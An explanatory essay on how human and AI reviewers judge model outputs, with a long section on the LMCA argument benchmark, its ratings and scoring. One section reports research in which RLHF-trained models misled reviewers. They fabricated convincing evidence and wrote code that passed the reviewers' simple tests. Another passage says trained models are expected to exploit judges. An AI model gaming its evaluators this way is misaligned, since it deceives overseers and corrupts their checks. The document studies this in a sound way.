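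A third cue is agreement with the user. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that training a model on human preferences can make it less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Pairwise comparison doesn't obviously prevent this. If one answer flatters the user and the other corrects them, seeing both may make the flattering one more attractive.

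### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A reviewer's weaknesses matter more once a model trains on the reviewer's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects reviewers' accuracy.

The researchers trained one small language model to answer reading questions from QuALITY and another to write programs. They had people check 250 outputs from each model before and after training. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run tests. None of the reviewers knew which version of the model had produced an output.

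The researchers tried three rewards. Two came from reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The third rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot showed that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
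|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The figures also indicate where the extra approval went. If the share of correct outputs stays constant, then

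rise in approved wrong outputs = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

where each term is a share of all outputs. For programs, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so practically all the additional approval went to programs that didn't work. With the Chatbot Arena reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points went to wrong answers. In the first row, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approval of right answers fell by 4.8. So the reviewers hadn't merely become more lenient. They had become worse at telling right from wrong.

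Reviewers seemed to try as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model fabricated more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests reviewers thought of. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied even more on their tests, which made the problem worse.

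When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Automatic checks can also be a poor reward, for example when they only require passing two easy tests.

Only the Chatbot Arena reward in this experiment came from pairwise votes, and the reviewers judged single outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that pairwise choices are worse than other judgements. The models had about 7 billion parameters each and were much weaker than current ones. Stronger models might mislead reviewers more because they argue better, or less because they are wrong less often.

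### AI judges as a test of the format

AI systems now do much of this judging. Researchers can study the format cheaply by giving an AI judge the same answers thousands of times, both singly and in pairs. The results may not apply to people, but they can help researchers choose which explanations to test.

Whitehouse and colleagues had eight language models grade responses from 1 to 5, either one at a time or two together, and inferred each model's preferences from the grades. Seeing both responses raised agreement with human preferences by 10 to 18 percentage points. GPT-4.1's agreement, for example, rose from 42% to 59%. The grades also moved closer to the human ones, so the gain didn't come only from breaking ties.

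This supports the idea that a second answer gives the judge a useful point of reference, even without a forced choice. Showing the models three graded examples helped much less. Detailed rubrics helped models that saw one response more than models that saw two, perhaps because the second response provided some of the same guidance. But the human reviewers had also seen both responses before rating them, so the models' agreement with them may have risen partly because the models now had the same information.

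Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found no significant difference between asking a language model which of two replies was better and working out the preference from separate scores. They tested twelve models on replies to hateful messages. Across models, instructions and the qualities judged, the p-value was 0.073 for replies to the same message and 0.188 for replies to different messages.

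Separate scores sometimes matched the experts better than direct choices did. When one model judged which replies were more coherent, its scores, converted into choices, agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.35, against 0.25 for its direct choices. Other models gave every reply the same score, so their converted scores were all ties.

The human standard again resembled one of the formats, because the experts had scored replies one at a time and the researchers had derived the experts' preferences from those scores. A fairer test of the two formats would compare both kinds of AI judgement with known answers, or with separate sets of human scores and human choices.

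When two answers are nearly equal in quality, an AI judge may also change its verdict if the comparison is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each, using 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight questions but departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale.

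The judges could declare ties, which weakens Yagubyan's conclusion that forced choice can turn weak preferences into unstable verdicts. On one question, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one, which is impossible with only two options because one would get at least half the votes. The study also doesn't report how often single scores would have put the answers in a different order from one trial to the next. With average gaps this small, that order may have been unstable too.

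### Choices for a review team

Forbidding ties makes reviewers guess, as Marcoci and colleagues suspected their raters had done. But allowing ties may yield fewer usable judgements, since some reviewers will declare a tie to avoid a hard decision. Christiano and colleagues had their program count half a vote for each clip when someone said the two were equally good, and ignore the pair when someone couldn't compare them. The distinction would be useful for arguments, where "these are equally strong" and "I can't follow either of them" call for different responses. None of these studies tested whether offering both options makes human verdicts more accurate.

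The order of the answers should be random. In Yagubyan's study, one judge most often preferred answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which he interprets as a bias towards whichever answer comes first. The evidence is ambiguous, because he also says that the order varied between trials, so the judge may have liked those particular answers. Randomising takes little effort and stops such a bias from favouring any model, but it doesn't restore the accuracy lost to the bias. Suppose a reviewer who normally picks the better answer 75% of the time instead takes the first one on a fifth of pairs, regardless of quality. With random order, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

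Reviewers also shouldn't know who or what produced an answer. Singh and colleagues hid the model's name, the experimental condition, the automated scores and other reviewers' judgements. Reviewers who see automated scores may defer to them, as Recchia and colleagues' participants could be swayed by knowing which answer a model preferred. Hiding the model's name helps less when the model has a recognisable style.

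Asking about one quality at a time can reveal differences that an overall verdict hides. Singh and colleagues compared stories from models given all their instructions at once with stories from models given them gradually. Among pairs that met the same share of the requirements, automated judges rated the all-at-once stories higher for structure but lower for originality.

But reviewers may not judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that had been written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A team could reduce this effect by having different people judge different qualities, as the same researchers did for assertiveness and error. Whitehouse and colleagues' reviewers reached high agreement (a Krippendorff's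 alpha of 0.84) with rubrics, worked examples, screening tests and feedback from trained experts. The study can't show how much each of these contributed, or how much of the agreement came from seeing two responses together.

Hosking and colleagues chose their format because an earlier study found the best agreement when people saw several outputs together and scored each one. A team that uses this format can still derive a preference from the scores. However, Singh and colleagues' three reviewers saw two answers together and used a shared rubric, and their absolute ratings still varied substantially.

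Written reasons help a team find out what went wrong. Wen and colleagues learned from reviewers' comments that the reviewers had been persuaded by invented statistics and had run tests that missed faults in the programs. One reviewer said the statistics were why they agreed with a wrong answer. But Hosking and colleagues warn that people's explanations are unlikely to reveal all their biases. For example, a reviewer who prefers an answer for its confident prose will probably praise its accuracy instead. Reasons also take time to write, so a team might ask for them only on a sample of pairs or when two reviewers disagree.

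Teams can measure reliability directly only by repeating pairs. Hosking and colleagues collected five extra judgements for 200 pairs and found that workers agreed much more about refusals than about factual errors. A team that repeats pairs can also test whether position affects judgements, by keeping the original order in half the repeats and reversing it in the rest. More changed judgements in the reversed half would suggest that it does. Wen and colleagues avoided showing anyone the same question twice because a reviewer might do better the second time, so the delay before a repeat should be long enough for people to forget the answers.

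Taking the majority verdict over repeated trials can also make an AI judge's results more repeatable. Yagubyan found that it took 11 trials on average for the majority to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias, however, because the judge will keep making the same mistake.

Many teams also include pairs with an obvious answer to catch reviewers who aren't paying attention. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study passed more than 97% of such checks and still trusted assertive answers too much. To find out whether reviewers can resist a misleading cue, a team needs harder test pairs, in which experts have found the longer or more confident answer to be wrong.

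## Human review of argument benchmarks and their items

Some benchmarks test how well AI models judge arguments. These benchmarks also need human reviewers, whose verdicts become the answer key, so a model that judges an argument correctly loses points if the reviewers got it wrong. The Aunt Dahlia argument comes from a benchmark of this kind, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). A September 2025 draft paper by Cooper and colleagues described 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gave the August 2026 totals as 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The team, mostly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the benchmark with Anthropic. The detailed figures on agreement between reviewers come from the draft, so they describe the smaller collection.

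### Rating critiques instead of positions

The project's first thesis is that philosophical arguments are less contentious to evaluate than conclusions, and its second is that arguments are easier still to evaluate in context. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. The objection is sensible if Alice has said nothing about infinity, but nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. Someone who sees only Bob's objection can't tell which is true. Every critique in LMCA therefore responds to a particular text.

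The team's general evidence is that although few high-level debates in philosophy have ever ended, both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because philosophers could agree on which arguments belong in a textbook and still disagree about how much each one weakens its target, which is what LMCA's reviewers have to estimate.

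### What the reviewers estimate

The positions come from books, blogs, online forums, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote some of the positions and 478 of the draft's 951 critiques. The team added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed, to make the benchmark difficult for them.

Reviewers give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What the reviewer estimates |
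|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one problem |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

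The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each independently have a 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, which matches the proportional fall in Z's probability from 75% to 62.5%.

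A long rubric covers harder cases. Reviewers should imagine that they find the position convincing and haven't yet thought of any objection. A bad argument added to a good one lowers the critique's correctness but usually not its strength. If the position is ambiguous, reviewers mainly use the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique gets little credit for a "priced in" point, the team's term for one that anyone who held the position would obviously already know.

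Reviewers don't see who or what wrote a critique, although they made some early ratings before the team hid this information. Short items take about 5 to 15 minutes each. According to an earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, some items take more than 30 minutes. In the study by Marcoci and colleagues, experts typically took about 14 seconds to choose between two rationales.

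LMCA's reviewers score critiques rather than choose between them. By default, they see all the critiques of one position in sequence, so they can judge each critique against the earlier ones. This gives them some of the benefit of a comparison. Comparing two scores from the same reviewer also cancels out that reviewer's general leniency. But reviewers have nothing to compare the first critique with, and the team sometimes added new critiques after rating the old ones. The draft reports no test of whether seeing the critiques together made the ratings more reliable.

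### Agreement between independent ratings

Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of score differences to measure how far apart two sets of ratings are. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength has 0.2, correctness and clarity have 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue have 0.05 each. If the human gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall scores count, since someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably score the rest.

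For the bad reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4 and Emery Cooper, the main reviewer, differed by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. The total difference is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

Three other reviewers each rated more than 100 of the critiques that Cooper had rated. Their average differences from her first ratings were:

| Reviewer | Critiques in common | Reviewer's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference on the same critiques |
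|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was the best model in the draft, and all three came closer to Cooper than it did. But their lead was modest for people who had studied the rubric and spent several minutes on each critique.

The weighted average uses the product of centrality and strength because reviewers often can't agree on how to divide the credit between the two scores. One critique in the collection objects that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think strategically. Four reviewers gave it strengths from 0.55 to 0.94, but the products of their two scores ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and their overall scores from 0.27 to 0.35. The reviewer who gave it a strength of 0.94 gave it a centrality of only 0.34,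 while Cooper gave it a strength of 0.67 and a centrality of 0.50, so their products were nearly the same.

Splitting the judgement into separate scores created disagreement here that the overall score didn't have, which complicates another of the team's theses, that specific qualities are sometimes easier to judge than overall merit. In Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' study, students and experts also agreed about as well on overall quality as on most narrower questions. The team kept its own separate scores because they helped reviewers make their ratings and understand each other's verdicts.

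### Ratings before and after discussion

Four reviewers independently rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Two others rated only some of them, one the first 43 and the other the first 23. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totaling 7 to 8 hours. If all six attended throughout, the discussion took about 50 person-minutes per critique. The instructions were to change a score only in response to an argument, and not just because others disagreed. The team kept every original rating.

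| Difference from the average final rating | All 52 critiques | The 23 that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Reviewers' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

These numbers overstate how close the reviewers were to the consensus, because each reviewer's own rating is part of the average. With four reviewers, a reviewer's final score is a third further from the average of the other three than from the average of all four. With six, it is a fifth further. GPT-5's ratings were not included in the average, so its disadvantage is smaller than the table suggests.

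Some of the convergence could be conformity, despite the instructions. The best evidence of real improvement comes from before the meetings, when Cooper rechecked most of her ratings without having seen anyone else's. Her average difference from the eventual consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Since all the reviewers ended up between 0.058 and 0.069, most of her movement happened without any pressure from the group. But she may have pulled the consensus towards her revised scores during the meetings, so the figures probably overstate how much rechecking helped. She had the best AI judges' verdicts available while rechecking, but the team's impression was that the verdicts helped much less than the rechecking itself.

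An organisation with one reviewer and some spare time could copy this cheaply. A second look also provides a measure of stability.

Most large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to gaps of 0.3 or less, which is still wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The team says that for scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, reviewers occasionally found no concrete reason for a gap smaller than 0.3. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a clear explanation. A forced choice might not help in the middle range, because two critiques that both deserve about 0.5 are also hard to rank.

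Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique's example is one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth. Its objection is that it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique an overall score of 0.35, and the other three reviewers gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They differed about how compelling the example was, and perhaps no further argument could settle that.

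Another dispute was about the critique of ethnic housing quotas that reviewers had scored anywhere from 0.13 to 0.70. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The reviewers disagreed about how far the position already took this objection into account, since anyone who proposes to relocate households presumably knows that it restricts the households' choice. More context in the position might have resolved the dispute, which gives some support to the second thesis.

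The most direct support for the first thesis comes from one critique. Reviewers held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true but ended up agreeing closely on how strong the critique was. This is only one case, and the draft gives no figure for how closely the same reviewers agreed about the positions themselves, so readers can't tell how much disagreement the team avoided by rating critiques rather than positions.

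### Scoring a model by its rankings

A benchmark also needs a rule for turning human ratings into a score for a model, and obvious rules can be misleading. Suppose the human ratings are all 0 or 1, and a model is right 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although it judges the critiques no better. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that gives every critique the average score, a little over 0.3.

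Their main alternative in the draft is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It works like this:

1. Take every pair of critiques of the same position to which the human gave different overall scores.
2. If the model puts the two in the same order as the human, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the human's scores. If it gives them equal scores, the loss is half that difference.
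3. Average the losses over the pairs for each position, then average over positions.

If a human gives critiques A, B and C scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, the model has swapped A and B. It loses 0.5 on that pair and nothing on the other two, so its error for this position is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. A model that reversed the whole order would have an error of (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.67, and one that ordered the critiques at random would average half that, or about 0.33.

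The weighting limits the penalty for reversing a pair that the human scored almost equally, such as 0.45 and 0.43, where the difference may be noise. Comparing only critiques of the same position means that both scores come from the same reviewer reading the same text, and that a model can't improve its result simply by rating most critiques as weak.

The method needs positions with both good and bad critiques. If the human scores for critiques A, B and C were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00, a model that swapped the first two would lose less than 0.02, and one that reversed the whole order would lose only 0.07. A position like this can hardly separate a good model from a bad one. Only 279 of the draft's 442 positions had two or more rated critiques, and many of the remaining difficulties come from positions with only bad ones.

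In the draft, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 across 255 positions and 856 pairs, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing loses half the available points, so two critiques of the same position must have differed by about 0.35 on average. GPT-5 therefore lost roughly 23% of the available points.

Human reviewers did much better than GPT-5 at ranking in the 52-critique test. Their first ratings had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 when measured against the average final ratings, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. GPT-5's scores differed from the consensus by at most about twice as much as a reviewer's, but its ranking error was about three to ten times as large. This suggests that the reviewers agreed on the order of the critiques even where their scores differed, as we would expect if people compare arguments more reliably than they score them. But GPT-5's ranking error has a margin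 of error of 0.07, so the test is too small to establish this.

### The ceiling of 85 and the latest scores

The current leaderboard uses a different measure, the LMCA score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model's score doesn't fall if its ratings are too high by a uniform amount or cover only a narrow part of the scale. But the correlation pools critiques of all the positions, so a model can again score higher by recognising which kinds of critique tend to be weak.

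Based on how closely reviewers agreed, the team estimates that the best possible judge would score about 85, because human ratings contain noise that no judge can predict. In the simplest model, each rating is the critique's true quality plus random error. The correlation between true quality and the ratings is the square root of the share of variation that comes from true quality. Since 0.85² is about 0.72, a ceiling of 85 would mean that a little over a quarter of the variation in the ratings is noise.

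LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. LMCA has a ceiling of 85 and the other two benchmarks have ceilings at or near 100, so the index has a ceiling of about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Cooper and colleagues reported that, as of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1. ACCoRD and DTBench can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56. The team said that the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling and loosely estimated that they would begin to approach it in about a year.

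These scores measure only judging. Cooper and colleagues have also tried using the collection to test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after reading the rubric and the existing critiques with their human scores. They call these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add a measure of writing to the index. That would let researchers compare a model's judging with its writing on the same positions, though the writing score would depend on another model's judgement.

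Other researchers already use LMCA to look for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles and found that the models' conceptual reasoning stayed largely the same. A constant bias in the human ratings matters less in a test like this because it affects the scores both before and after training.

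### One reviewer's judgement

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The critiques received 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 of them were rated by only one person, usually Cooper. In the draft, the team said it would probably have more critiques rated or checked twice. The number of ratings beyond the first for each critique rose from 507 to 679, but the average number of ratings per critique fell slightly, from 1.53 to 1.46.

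The team answers that other reviewers independently rated hundreds of the same critiques and came reasonably close to her scores. Her ratings are therefore unlikely to be eccentric in general, but this agreement can't correct the ones nobody else has checked. She gave the critique about freedom and missing legs 0.35, well below everyone else's score, but the average across its four reviewers is 0.63. If she had been the only reviewer, a model that gave it 0.70 would have looked badly wrong.

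A reviewer's consistent bias can also distort the estimated ceiling. If a reviewer always gives too little credit to objections that rely on intuition, other reviewers will disagree with those scores, and an estimate based on agreement will treat the bias as noise. But the bias is predictable, so a model that learned it could score above 85 by copying the reviewer's mistakes.

Cooper also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in a large collection, but it misses those that the reviewer and the models share. It can also make the models look better, since a reviewer who revisits only the disagreements will mostly move closer to the models when she changes her mind.

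Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a shared mistake. Four of the six reviewers also wrote the draft, and they presumably have similar ideas about what makes an argument good. Cooper and colleagues accept that different reviewers might have produced different results. The three reviewers of the good Aunt Dahlia reply had no disagreement to discuss, so Pigden's doubt about its opening concession wouldn't have come up under the team's procedure.

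### Critiques that sound like AI

Reviewers can often tell when a language model wrote a critique, even if its source is hidden. Most model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, while long critiques by the team are almost always strong. A reviewer might mark down a critique because it sounds like AI, and a model under test might score well just by recognising the style.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model on the expert ratings, which provides some evidence on how models use style. The researchers prompted Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate each critique with a digit from 0 to 9. They calculated its rating by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Training moved probability towards the expert's rating and nearby digits, so a near miss was penalized less than a distant one.

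They trained on ratings partly because LMCA has few written explanations, and they considered writing out good reasoning about a critique much more demanding for a person than judging the critique. They work closely with such ratings, but they give no measurements to show that judging is easier than writing.

Before training, the model greatly overrated weak critiques. In one test set, experts had given 100 critiques an overall score of 0.1 or less. The untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. Across five ways of dividing the data, training closed about half the gap in ranking error between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

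The difference between 29% and 10% could mean that the untrained model mistook fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. It could also come from how the team built LMCA, since they picked some model-written critiques because AI judges overrated them.

The researchers tested the trained model on rewritten versions of the critiques to see whether it had only learned to rank critiques in a certain style lower. It kept its advantage over the untrained model. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions. Longer training on one division, with only 262 critiques, cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

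The model can't simply have memorised the critiques' wording. The researchers acknowledge that it may still rely on superficial features that survive a rewrite. One such feature could be the number of separate points a critique makes. The experiment also tests only the model's use of style. To find out whether style affects the human ratings, the team could ask one group of reviewers to score strong human critiques rewritten by a language model, and a different group to score the originals.

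The researchers hope to use judges like this as reward models to train other models to reason better. They expect the models being trained to find and exploit weaknesses in the judge, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to exploit those of human reviewers.

### Checking questions and answers

The other two benchmarks in the index use questions with right answers, so the reviewer's job is to check that each question is sound and its expected answer is correct.

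DTBench covers decision theory, particularly situations where other agents can predict your choice or are copies of you. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone and leave behind a smaller sum you could also have taken. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions, nearly all original and written by Oesterheld. The index uses 407 of them. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take only the closed box, and have no agreed answer.

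Deciding which group a question belongs to also requires judging arguments. Philosophers can agree on what a decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem while disagreeing about what a person should do. A reviewer who finds one theory obviously right might mistake the question of what a person should do for the question of what the theory recommends.

Cooper independently validated every answer, but it is unclear from the announcement whether she solved the questions before seeing Oesterheld's answers. A second expert who solves a question unaided will probably notice a wrong answer key, because their own answer won't match it. Judging the key without solving the question first is quicker, but Trouche and colleagues suspected that people may examine an argument less carefully when they already accept its conclusion.

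A sufficiently accurate model can help find errors in a benchmark. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly and got about eight wrong. Rechecking those eight would take little time and would show whether the model or the benchmark was wrong on each. This check would miss any questions that the model and both experts got wrong.

ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, the probability a model gives for A in one conversation must be at least as high as the probability it gives for A and B together in another. Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated checker screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the index.

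The announcement doesn't say how many constraints people rejected, so the quality of the remaining 13,000 or so is hard to judge. If reviewers looked at 600 constraints and approved 567, about 5% of those that passed the automated checker were unsuitable. If they looked at 1,134, half were. The announcement also doesn't say whether reviewers compared arguments for and against a constraint or just read it and decided.

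Comparing the arguments for and against a constraint might help reviewers catch mistakes they would miss by reading the constraint alone. For example, a hypothetical constraint could require a model to consider it at least as likely that some AI system will be conscious by 2050 as that some AI system will suffer by then. Someone who defines suffering by its effects on behaviour could reject this without contradicting themselves. A reviewer who reads only the constraint may never think of that objection, because suffering seems to require consciousness. If the reviewer sees the objection next to the best defence of the constraint, they have to decide which is stronger.

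Suppose 10 of every 100 constraints are flawed, and a reviewer who compares the two arguments picks the right one 75% of the time. The reviewer approves 67.5 of the 90 sound constraints and 2.5 of the 10 flawed ones. The share of flawed constraints falls from 10% to 2.5 / 70, or about 3.6%. If a second reviewer of equal skill must also approve, and their mistakes are independent, the share falls to about 1.2%. If both overlook the same objections, the second reviewer removes few of the remaining flawed constraints.

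The first reviewer also rejects 22.5 sound constraints for every 7.5 flawed ones. A team that has 14,000 candidates and needs only a few hundred can accept that loss. The greater danger is that reviewers will mostly reject constraints that have a plausible objection, whether or not the objection succeeds. The benchmark would then consist of constraints that nobody would dispute, and models could score well on it without being consistent about anything difficult.
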